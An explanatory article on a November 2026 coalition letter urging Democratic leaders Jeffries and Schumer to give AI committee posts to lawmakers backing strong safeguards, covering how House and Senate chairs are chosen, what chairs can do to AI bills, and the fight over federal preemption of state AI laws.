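# The November 2026 Letter Asking Democratic Leaders to Keep Big Tech Allies Out of AI Committee Posts

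## The letter and the Congress it addressed

On 5 November 2026, two days after the Democratic Party won both chambers of the US Congress, the advocacy group Demand Progress announced that more than 50 organizations had written to the party's House and Senate leaders, Representative Hakeem Jeffries and Senator Chuck Schumer, both of New York. The groups wanted important committee posts to go to lawmakers who would regulate artificial intelligence firmly. Those posts matter because committee members rewrite most bills, or let them die, before a full chamber votes.

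The available information about the letter comes from Demand Progress's press release, which Targeted News Service redistributed under the headline "Groups Ask Schumer, Jeffries to Support Strong AI Guardrails in New Congress". Demand Progress wrote in the opening sentence that the coalition wanted the two men "to appoint lawmakers committed to enacting strong safeguards on AI" to key committees. The reposted text names no signers, individual lawmakers or particular committees. It also gives no reasons for the request, so the groups' likely reasons have to be inferred from what Demand Progress published in the year and a half before.

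Both men were still minority leaders on the day of the announcement, and Demand Progress addressed them by that title. Republicans would run every committee until the new Congress convened on 3 January 2027. Neither man had yet secured the top job in the new majority. House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker, the presiding officer of the House, by 251 votes to 11 in mid-November, according to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026). Senate Democrats chose Schumer again over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The groups therefore wrote while both men were asking their colleagues for votes, which is a good time to ask a politician for something, though a leader's say over committee posts is limited.

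### Committees, chairs and a possible new panel

A standing committee is a permanent committee of the House or Senate that handles bills on set subjects, such as commerce or the courts. Its chair, always a member of the majority party, sets its agenda. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party and is usually first in line to become chair if the majority changes, as it was about to in both chambers. At a markup, the committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. A bill that never gets a markup seldom becomes law on its own, though lawmakers can add its text to a larger bill.

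A chamber can also create a select committee for a particular purpose. Such committees are often temporary, and some have no power to approve bills. No standing committee deals with AI alone, and Democrats spent much of November arguing over whether to create a select committee that would. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado urged Schumer and Van Hollen to consider a Select Committee on AI, which could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked that it have "power and resources" but did not say whether it should be able to approve bills. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) described his proposal as part of a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set guardrails quickly.

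The idea of a select panel also came up in the House. Lau and colleagues noted that Jeffries had declined in October to rule one out, while some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. This slightly complicates the request from the groups behind the letter, because "key committees" could mean only the standing committees that already handle technology bills, or it could also include a panel that did not yet exist and whose members the leaders would have to choose.

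### Supporters of safeguards, or opponents of Big Tech

In its published wording, Demand Progress described the kind of lawmaker the groups want in AI posts but did not describe anyone they want kept out. That wording does not support summarizing the letter as a request that Democratic leaders keep "Big Tech allies" out of those posts.

The two versions would often favor the same people, since the number of chairs is limited. But the positive version would select lawmakers for what they intend to do about AI, while the negative one would exclude them for their ties to the industry. Someone who took donations from technology executives and then voted for strict rules would pass the first test and could well fail the second. Someone with no industry ties who thinks regulation is premature would fail the first and pass the second.

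"Ties" mostly means money, which reaches politics by several routes. A political action committee, or PAC, gives limited sums directly to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, favors a single federal approach to AI over state laws. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the largest technology companies, put the super PAC's receipts at more than $50 million and urged Democrats to disavow its support. A dark money group is a political nonprofit that need not disclose its donors, so voters may see its advertisements without learning who paid for them.

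There is reason to suspect that the groups also wanted Big Tech allies kept out of the posts. In December 2018, when Nancy Pelosi was about to become speaker, 19 groups made a similar demand, urging her "to limit the power of corporate-aligned Democrats" on the most powerful House committees. Common Dreams (2018) publicized their letter, and Demand Progress hosted the text. More recently, Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) applied that label to the lawmakers Jeffries had picked to lead the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a party policy panel he created in December 2025. On the day of the letter, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, published *Voters Handed Congress a Mandate to Confront Corporate Power and Technofascism* (2026), which called on Democrats to choose leaders ready to challenge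 corporate gatekeepers, "including when their influence reaches inside the Democratic Party". Her article shows that the argument for exclusion was circulating that week, but it is not evidence of what the 50 groups wrote.

The positive wording has its own weakness, since almost anyone can claim to meet it. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported a separate appeal, also on 5 November, from the Chamber of Progress, a center-left trade group whose backers include technology companies. The group, too, hoped a Democratic majority would bring more attention to consumer protection, along with wider access to the benefits of technology. In a panel discussion published as *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, said, "Every politician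 says we are against AI." He expected progressives, centrists and conservatives to propose quite different policies while all claiming to be tough on the industry.

If he is right, the request depends on the words "strong" and "committed", and the published wording sets no standard for either. A leader could fill every post with people who had once praised guardrails in a speech and truthfully say he had done what the groups asked.

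### The group that convened the letter

Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy nonprofit that programmer and activist Aaron Swartz helped found in 2010. It first became widely known for campaigning against internet copyright bills. Like other American advocacy nonprofits, it has no general legal duty to name its donors publicly, which an opponent could fairly raise in a dispute about who supports whom.

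Congress's recent work on AI has mostly been about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Without a broad federal AI law, states have written their own rules, which a preemptive law could void even if Congress put nothing in their place. In August 2025, after the Senate had struck a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill, Demand Progress (2025) and its allies wrote to Schumer that "the days of deferring to Big Tech talking points" were over. They argued that the companies lose when legislators have to vote on their demands in public. That argument matters for committee posts because a chair can settle a bill's fate without a recorded vote.

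Three months later the same dispute resumed. In Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), parents' groups, unions, artists, environmentalists and educators asked Congress not to attach a ban on state AI laws to a defense spending bill. Lawmakers often attach other measures to such bills because they have to pass every year.

In December 2025 Demand Progress turned to the Democratic leadership, releasing a poll in which 70 percent of Democratic voters and 79 percent of independents wanted the party's congressional leaders to oppose a preemption bill. Only 15 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of independents wanted them to support one. The size of the gap deserves some caution, because an advocacy group published the poll during its own campaign and answers on a subject as unfamiliar as preemption depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. It is more telling that Jeffries had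 avoided taking a position earlier that week, saying that the issue "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet".

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then introduced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, published in June 2026, the coalition warned the leaders of both parties that the bill would stop states from regulating AI. The signers included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen, though these groups may not have signed the November letter.

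The Obernolte-Trahan bill probably best explains why the groups wrote about appointments. If only Republicans had supported preemption, the election would have settled most of the matter, and the choice of Democratic chair would have mattered little. Because Democrats were divided on preemption, a change of majority could put a committee under a lawmaker who agreed with the groups or one who did not.

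Fewer organizations signed in November than in either of the two earlier campaigns. The coalition had only two days between the election and the announcement, which may be the whole explanation. Some groups may also be willing to oppose a bill but reluctant to tell a party leader whom to promote, since they will need meetings with whoever gets the job.

Schumer was majority leader in 2023, when Congress first took up modern AI systems in earnest, and he organized nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and others briefed senators. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg objected to the format at the time. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they complained that the resulting report dwelt on new funding and had little about guardrails. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data all failed in those years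 despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to the failure, while Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Both explanations could be true, though Hickok and Rotenberg do not show that public hearings would have changed any votes. Still, the episode explains why advocates might not assume that a Democratic majority under Schumer would produce binding rules.

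### What the voters decided

By 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, Democrats held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three still open, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. AI had been a prominent issue in the campaign. Hickok and Rotenberg reported that in NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 76 percent opposed building a new data center in their community. Voters also favored restrictions on data center development in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

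The 56 percent figure is limited evidence of how voters view AI, because the question asked about AI and data centers together. A data center is a building full of computers that uses a great deal of electricity and often water, and a person can vote against one out of worry over the power bill while having no opinion about safety tests for AI models. The ballot measures concerned only data centers. The figure also doesn't show which way the issue moved the people who called it a major factor. Surveys by the Pew Research Center measure opinion about AI more directly. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, when only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. But a party leader can't determine from this general concern which of two Democrats should run a committee.

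The advocates on Hendrix's panel were fairly restrained about the result, though they had every reason to claim it for their cause. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the vote was about affordability and a sense of powerlessness. Chen thought opposition to President Donald Trump would be the vote's most durable element. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen saw resentment of the industry in races around the country and pointed to huge spending by AI and technology companies, most of it on the Republican side. He expected Congress to be newly willing to take on the companies. But he recalled that an earlier burst of interest in regulation, after ChatGPT appeared, had lasted about six months, and said the direction of this one was "very much up for grabs".

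The new majority's powers are uneven, which affects what the groups could hope to gain from the right appointments. Democrats can investigate almost at will, and no president can veto a subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected lawmakers' promises of inquiries into AI companies, chip exports, data centers, surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that officials would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing".

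Radsch conceded that legislation still faces the filibuster and the presidential veto. Under the filibuster, senators can hold up most bills unless 60 of them vote to end debate, so the 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, which is more than Democrats have in either chamber.

These limits are a bigger obstacle to a strict federal safety law than to a preemption bill. A safety law would have to win over some Republican senators and a president who has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A preemption bill with some Democratic support might well win over both. So for the next two years, a chair who lets a preemption bill through may hurt the groups more than a chair who writes tough rules would help them.

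## How committee chairs are chosen and what they can do to an AI bill

In each chamber, a party steering committee recommends members for committee seats and chairs, and the party's members then vote on its choice of chair by secret ballot. Jeffries and Schumer therefore can't appoint the chairs of the standing committees that handle AI on their own, though they have plenty of influence over who sits on the steering committees. But nearly all the Democrats in line to run the main AI committees were already the ranking members before the election, and House rules in particular make ranking members hard to replace.

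### The House: a nomination, then a secret ballot

House Democrats' Steering and Policy Committee nominates the chairs of all but three standing committees, according to *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The party leader nominates the chairs of the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major bills, and the House Administration Committee, which oversees House operations and federal election law. The caucus of all House Democrats elects the Budget Committee chair directly.

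The caucus rules direct the steering committee to weigh merit, length of service on the committee, the diversity of the caucus and "degree of commitment to the Democratic agenda". Groups that want a nominee's views on AI to count can most naturally appeal to the last criterion, but it doesn't help them much while the party is divided on preemption, since both sides can claim to be committed to the agenda.

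The steering committee does not have to follow seniority, though long service still counts for a great deal. WGAU's *Time for term limits?* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, listed likely chairs who had been their party's senior member on the same committee since 2005, 2011 and 2013. Jeffries told reporters then that seniority had always been a factor but not the only one, and two recent contests support this. In December 2024, Jerrold Nadler of New York gave up the top Democratic post on Judiciary after the more junior Jamie Raskin of Maryland challenged him. Six months later, Robert Garcia of California, then in his second term, won the top post on Oversight against Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, who had served in the House since 2001. Both Raskin and Garcia ran for their posts and gathered votes from colleagues.

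Jeffries has the most influence over the makeup of the steering committee itself. Under the House Democratic Caucus' older *Rules of the Democratic Caucus* (2020), the Speaker chairs the committee and appoints up to 15 members. Regional groups of Democrats elect 12 more, and most of the rest have automatic seats because they hold another party or committee post. One of those seats goes to the chair of Energy and Commerce, probably the most important House committee for AI. Roll Call reported that Ed Case of Hawaii once proposed removing the automatic seats for chairs and some of the leader's picks, but his colleagues set the proposal aside after several members spoke against it.

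Rivals can get on the caucus ballot more easily when the post is vacant, because members can then nominate any Democrat who serves on the committee. If the steering committee's nominee led the committee in the previous Congress, a rival gets on the ballot only if at least 14 steering members voted for someone else or at least 50 Democrats, about a fifth of the new caucus, ask in writing for more nominations. The 2020 rules defined "chair" to include a ranking member. If the current rules keep that definition, a Democrat who served as ranking member has the same protection as a sitting chair when Democrats take the majority. Under the 2020 rules, members could still vote down an unopposed nominee, and the steering committee then had five days to offer another.

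The secret ballot can help outside groups because it lets a junior member vote against a powerful colleague without fear of punishment, but it also prevents those groups from checking whether a member who promised to oppose a candidate did so. After the caucus votes, the full House elects the committees by resolution. By long custom, each party lets the other write the resolution for its own members.

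Subcommittees do much of the detailed work on technology bills, and leaders have even less control over who runs them. The Democrats on each committee bid for subcommittee chairs in order of their seniority on the full committee, and their committee colleagues then approve the choices, nearly always by voice vote. On the most sought-after committees, including Energy and Commerce, the steering committee must also approve them. This requirement dates from 2004, when Nancy Pelosi, then minority leader, backed it to make members in key posts vote with the party. Opponents feared it would strengthen her, since she appointed many of the steering committee's members, according to Roll Call's *Rules Change Passes* (2004). The steering committee can therefore reject a candidate over their record on AI, but bidding would then restart with the same members in the same order of seniority.

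### The Senate: seniority by custom

Senate Democrats, who call their caucus the Democratic Conference, give their leader more say at the start of the process. Under the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Rules for the Democratic Conference* (2022), the leader appoints the steering committee's chair and members after consulting a few other party officers, and the conference confirms the leadership appointments. On 3 December, Schumer named Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts as the steering committee's chair, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). His list separates some party posts that the 2022 rules combine, so other details of those rules may also have changed.

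The steering committee recommends a chair for each committee, and the conference votes by secret ballot even when there is only one candidate. If that candidate doesn't win a majority, any Democratic senator can nominate someone else. The published rules don't require the steering committee to choose the most senior Democrat, but by custom it usually does (Roll Call, 2020). Until Senate Democrats changed their rules in December 2020, chairs also had first pick of the best subcommittees, so senior members "could control the flow of legislation" from beginning to end (The Intercept, 2021). Now a senator who leads a major committee must wait until every colleague has chosen a post before taking a subcommittee.

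The full Senate's approval is normally a formality. *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (Greene 2024) traces the last vote by ballot on committee assignments to 1953. Still, senators can debate the resolutions, and committees keep their old members until new assignments pass. In 2021, when runoff elections left control of the chamber unsettled, the new assignments came a month into the session. A similar delay in January 2027 would temporarily keep Republicans as committee chairs.

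### What the two leaders can decide

As Speaker, Jeffries would have the most freedom with a select committee, because he could choose its Democratic members, including the chair, without a caucus vote. He would have nearly as much freedom with Rules and House Administration, though the caucus could reject his nominees. Schumer doesn't have quite the same power, because the conference rules require even select committee seats to go through the steering committee and a conference vote. Greene found, however, that in practice the floor leaders name their own parties' members of the Select Committee on Intelligence. An AI select committee would therefore give Jeffries more personal power than it would give Schumer.

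Both leaders can indirectly influence who gets vacant chairs and new committee seats. Democrats will have many new committee seats because they won at least 259 House seats in 2026, up from 215 in 2024, and the parties usually divide committee seats in proportion to their strength in the chamber. The steering committee will fill the new seats, including those on Energy and Commerce. A few new committee members who care about AI would have votes at every markup, which may be worth more to the groups than a sympathetic chair of a minor subcommittee.

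Democratic leaders have little influence over posts that sitting ranking members want to keep. Jeffries could encourage someone to challenge a long-serving committee leader, but the challenger would have to win a secret ballot. If the challenger lost, Jeffries would have made an enemy of a chair whose cooperation he needs for two years. The groups wrote to the wrong people about these posts, because rank-and-file Democrats cast the votes and a campaign against a particular chair would have to persuade them.

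Term limits would open up more posts than any appeal to a leader. House Republicans generally allow a committee leader three terms. House Democrats rejected a six-year limit by a wide margin in 2022 but have taken the matter up again. A panel under Mike Levin of California was due to review rule changes on 4 December, including limits for committee leaders, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Inch Closer to Committee Term Limits* (2026). The Congressional Black Caucus has long been the main defender of seniority in the House, but some of its members now want change, according to Political Wire's *Black Caucus Rift Grows Over Seniority Rules* (2026). Senate Democrats planned to vote on several proposals of their own on 9 December. A proposal from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York would force out four of the party's committee leaders in 2029, including Maria Cantwell of Washington on Commerce,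 according to Political Wire's *Democrats Divided On Term Limits for Committee Chairs* (2026). That would be too late for the new Congress, and term limits would remove chairs whether or not the groups like them.

### The committees that handle AI

Six committees matter most, and because their subjects overlap, a bill's wording can decide which one it goes to. A bill that treats a chatbot as an unsafe consumer product will probably go to a commerce committee, while one that treats the chatbot's maker as a monopolist will go to Judiciary.

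| Committee | Main AI subjects | Democrat in line to chair | Position before the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection, data privacy, communications, electricity for data centers | Frank Pallone, New Jersey | Ranking member |
| House Judiciary | Antitrust, copyright, civil liberties | Jamie Raskin, Maryland | Ranking member |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Federal research, technical standards and testing | Zoe Lofgren, California | Ranking member |
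| House Oversight | Government use of AI, investigations across federal agencies | Robert Garcia, California | Ranking member |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Consumer protection, communications, research, standards | Maria Cantwell, Washington | Ranking member |
| Senate Judiciary | Antitrust, copyright, civil liberties | Sheldon Whitehouse, Rhode Island | Committee member; Dick Durbin, the ranking member, was retiring |

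Some of these expectations are firmer than others. Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce since 2015, told the Associated Press that he intended to lead it again and called term limits for chairs "very undemocratic". Bardella (2026), in *THE REPORT*, a newsletter on congressional investigations, already called Raskin and Garcia incoming chairmen on 13 November but did not report a caucus vote. Yemi, in *Trump DOJ’s worst nightmare is about to take the Senate gavel*, cited a Bloomberg Law report that Whitehouse was poised to take over Judiciary. The expectation for Lofgren is based on the custom that ranking members become chairs.

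Pallone and Cantwell will probably matter most to the groups that wrote the letter, because a general law on AI companies, or a law to override state laws, would most naturally go to their committees. They would also be among the hardest for the leaders to replace.

### From referral to the floor

A bill first goes to a committee. In the House, the Speaker chooses the committee on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. The Speaker can send one bill to several committees, with one in the lead and deadlines for the others. The Senate usually sends a bill only to the committee that handles the bill's main subject. Extra referrals can slow a bill down because each additional committee has a chair who may want changes.

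The chair then picks the subjects and dates of hearings and most of the witnesses, and need not schedule anything on a bill. Both chambers let a majority of a committee's members call a meeting over the chair's objection, but this seldom happens because members of the majority party would have to publicly oppose the chair, who decides which of their own bills advance. Roll Call (2022) reported that John Larson of Connecticut proposed a stronger remedy in 2022, partly because party leaders hadn't taken up his Social Security bill. His proposed caucus rule would require committee markups and floor votes for bills with wide Democratic support.

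The chair usually chooses the text that members will amend at markup, which may be a new draft that replaces most of the original bill. A chair can use that draft to weaken a strict AI bill before anyone votes, for example by cutting the fines or making a required safety test voluntary. Members who object then need a majority to restore the original language.

But the chair also needs a majority of the committee. Suppose a House committee has 30 Democrats and 20 Republicans, roughly the balance in the new House. If all the Republicans favor preemption, six Democrats could join them and add it to a related bill by a vote of 26 to 24. A chair who opposes preemption and knows those six Democrats support it might prefer not to hold a markup, even if that also delays a safety measure the chair likes.

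A bill that wins the committee's vote still has to reach the floor. House rules require the chair to promptly "report" an approved bill by formally sending it to the full House, but the Rules Committee and the Speaker largely control what happens next. In the Senate the majority leader decides which bills to call up, and opponents can filibuster even the motion to start debate.

### Ways around a chair

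House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures in a full House. They usually have to wait until the committee has held the bill for 30 legislative days, and the signatures are public. Petitions rarely succeed, because signing one defies the majority's leaders. But the threshold would be easier than usual to reach for preemption. If all 173 Republicans signed, they would need 45 Democrats, about one in six. In that case, a Democratic chair could stop a preemption bill only while fewer than 45 Democrats were willing to break publicly with their party and sign.

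Party leaders can bypass a committee chair more easily. The Speaker can have the Rules Committee send a bill to the floor that no other committee has approved, or can bring it up under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate majority leader can use a procedural rule to place a new bill directly on the calendar of business without sending it to a committee. The chair can then no longer block the bill, though it may still need 60 votes.

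Leaders can also attach a measure to a must-pass defense or spending bill. Senior lawmakers often settle these bills in private negotiations, where a committee chair has influence but may not make the final decision. Supporters of preemption tried this route in 2025, and it is the hardest one for outside groups to monitor. A reliable chair offers limited protection against it if the party leader wants the deal.

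A chair is therefore strongest when the party leader agrees or doesn't much care. A chair can let a bill die quietly without anyone else's consent, but making it law requires the cooperation of a committee majority, the party leader and the other chamber.

### How much a chair gains

A chair's influence is hard to measure because lawmakers who become chairs may already be unusually skilled or well connected. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, political scientists at the University of Chicago, dealt with this by comparing how the same lawmakers did before and after gaining a post. Lasting traits such as talent or a safe seat can't explain an improvement between the two periods.

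In *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016) they applied this design to decades of records on committee assignments and federal spending. Ordinary seats on powerful committees brought a member's constituents little extra money. Only the chairs of the Appropriations subcommittees, which write the annual spending bills, got more for their constituents, and only from programs under their own subcommittee. The pair's later study of legislation, *Congressional Committees, Legislative Influence, and the Hegemony of Chairs* (2018), likewise found that chairs gain far more influence than ordinary committee members.

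This supports the groups' decision to concentrate on a few top posts, and it counts somewhat against the hope that a few new members could change a committee. But a study of chairs' success with their own bills and programs can easily miss the bills they never schedule, which may matter more in a dispute over preemption. The comparison also can't rule out the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. A ranking member becomes a chair when the party wins the majority, which helps all its members, so a careful estimate has to separate the effect of the post from the effect of the majority.

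### A bill that cleared committee and went no further

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill, would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over competitors' products. It had little to do with AI, but it drew the same companies into a fight over the same committees when Democrats controlled both chambers.

The House Judiciary Committee approved its version 24–20 in June 2021, but House leaders never brought it to the floor. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a Senate version that October. On 20 January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee, under Durbin, approved it 16–6, with all 11 Democrats and five of the 11 Republicans in favor. In February the committee also approved a bill to open up app stores, 20–2.

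Both Senate bills then needed floor time from Schumer, who repeatedly said he doubted they had enough votes. In July 2022 he told donors the platform bill was unlikely to pass. Klobuchar and Warren disagreed, as did the Republicans Grassley, Josh Hawley and Lindsey Graham. The Senate never voted on either bill, and both died when that Congress ended in January 2023. In their August 2025 letter to Schumer, Demand Progress and its allies wrote that his explanation had "strained credulity" in 2022 and looked worse in hindsight.

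The committee vote gives the groups some support. In the 50–50 Senate, the platform bill needed ten Republicans to overcome a filibuster if every Democrat backed it, and five Republicans had already voted for it in committee. But Schumer's doubts had some basis. Some Democrats who voted yes in committee, including both senators from California, voiced reservations about the text, and the bill would have needed another Republican for each Democrat it lost. Without a floor vote, nobody can say who was right. A vote would at least have put each senator on record, which is much of what the groups wanted.

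The Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act, a smaller antitrust measure that helped pay for enforcement against large companies, passed the Senate 88–8 as part of the big spending package of December 2022. Its passage shows that leaders could fit technology legislation into a must-pass bill when they wanted to. The other bills might still have failed, since they threatened the platforms far more.

The chairs in both chambers did what the advocates wanted and the bill still failed, which complicates the case for a campaign about committee posts. A friendly chair of Commerce or Judiciary in 2027 would face the same obstacle, and the Senate majority leader would probably be the same man.

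### Schumer's forums

The following year Schumer tried to lead on AI without relying on the committees. He ran the AI Insight Forums with a small bipartisan group of senators between September and December 2023, and could choose the subjects and speakers, as a chair normally does. Senators from every committee could attend, which was a sensible way to handle overlapping jurisdictions.

But he gave up the openness of committee work. Committees hold most hearings in public and publish a record of them, while the Senate never released a full account of the forums, as Hickok and Rotenberg noted.

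The forums also couldn't write a law, so after working outside the committees for most of a year, Schumer still needed them to produce the bills. In May 2024 his group published its conclusions as a "roadmap", and he then called the committee chairs together. In the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*, he said he had "urged our Chairs to report out legislation" on biased algorithms, deepfakes, workers and several other subjects. He could only urge them because a leader has no simple way to order a chair to hold a markup.

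### Subpoenas

A chair can also investigate companies and agencies with subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A ranking member can write letters but usually can't compel an answer. For example, when Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked Corey Lewandowski, a former Homeland Security official, for contracting records, his lawyer replied that she had no power to demand them. Bardella reported that Hassan, who was in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, renewed the request after the election and pointed out that she would have that power in January.

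Lofgren began preparing in the same way on 12 November, when she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve records that might bear on her committee's inquiries, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). A chair could likewise tell an AI developer to preserve its records, then demand its internal safety tests or its correspondence with the White House.

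Subpoena power formally belongs to the committee, but many House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone. The House can also give a chair that authority before the committee adopts its rules. It did this in January 2025 so that the Judiciary chair could subpoena former Attorney General Merrick Garland, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. Senate committees more often require the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. With a Democratic majority on each committee, a determined chair could usually win that vote.

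Enforcing a subpoena is harder. The House can hold someone in contempt by majority vote, but a criminal case depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president. In the Senate, going to court to enforce a subpoena normally takes a vote of the full chamber, which a filibuster can block. A technology company is still less able to resist than a federal official. It can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice secret, and it could lose customers in a public fight over hidden safety tests. Most companies would probably negotiate over which documents to produce, and the chair would decide what to accept.

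## The dispute over state AI laws behind the demand

A chair's power to let a bill die matters most to these groups in the dispute over state AI laws. That dispute began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2025, when the Republican majority, led by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, wrote a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the committee's part of a large budget bill. Pallone and the other Democrats on the committee voted no. The full House passed the bill later that month with the moratorium still in it.

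In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. That let it stay in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority but has to deal mainly with taxes and spending. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a five-year version and then backed out. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the ban from the bill.

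Opponents of preemption have cited that vote ever since, but the Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. The moratorium also would have blocked state laws without replacing them, and some senators who rejected it might accept a bill that replaced those laws with federal rules. Pallone and Cantwell both opposed the moratorium, so the groups had more reason to wonder what compromise either might accept than to fear a repeat of it.

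### The defense bill and the executive order

Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, and by 19 November they were circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump declared the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters hoped to attach the measure to the annual defense bill.

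On 19 November, more than 250 organizations sent Congress their letter opposing this plan. The signers included the software organization Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Demand Progress, which also ran a petition campaign. The defense bill that congressional negotiators released on 7 December contained no preemption.

Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), its two main provisions required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and denied states with "onerous" AI laws access to some federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which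 enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to override state law.

By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both sued over the original act, but no court had ruled when Polis signed the replacement. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Polis had voiced doubts about the original act when he signed it in 2024 and legislators had already delayed it once.

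### The Great American AI Act

Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would still require a bipartisan compromise in Congress. Obernolte and Trahan attempted one. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for public comment that they had not yet introduced. Two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and two Republicans joined them.

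For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, while letting states regulate how people and businesses use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) listed the laws that Trahan's office expected it to affect. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of a law on watermarking AI content. The draft would also "federalize" the laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

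The word "federalize" was confusing. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override the state frontier laws. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. Roll Call's reading seems more likely, since Trahan's office wanted a federal standard to take over from those laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce it.

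In return, the draft would impose binding federal duties on frontier developers. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Twice a year, a federally licensed outside organization would check whether the plan was good enough and whether the company was following it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Employees who reported problems would gain legal protection, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year for three years. The center's authority would then expire unless Congress renewed it.

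Some of these duties were weaker than state law. The draft gave developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if the danger was imminent. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. But a federal rule would cover the whole country, and most states had no frontier AI law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged it harmful overall as written because of its preemption.

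The draft also had trouble on the Republican side. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the general effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to Guthrie's committee for a bill.

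### Why a three-year freeze alarmed the groups

On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to take preemption out of the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Two days later the coalition of more than 130 groups sent its own letter.

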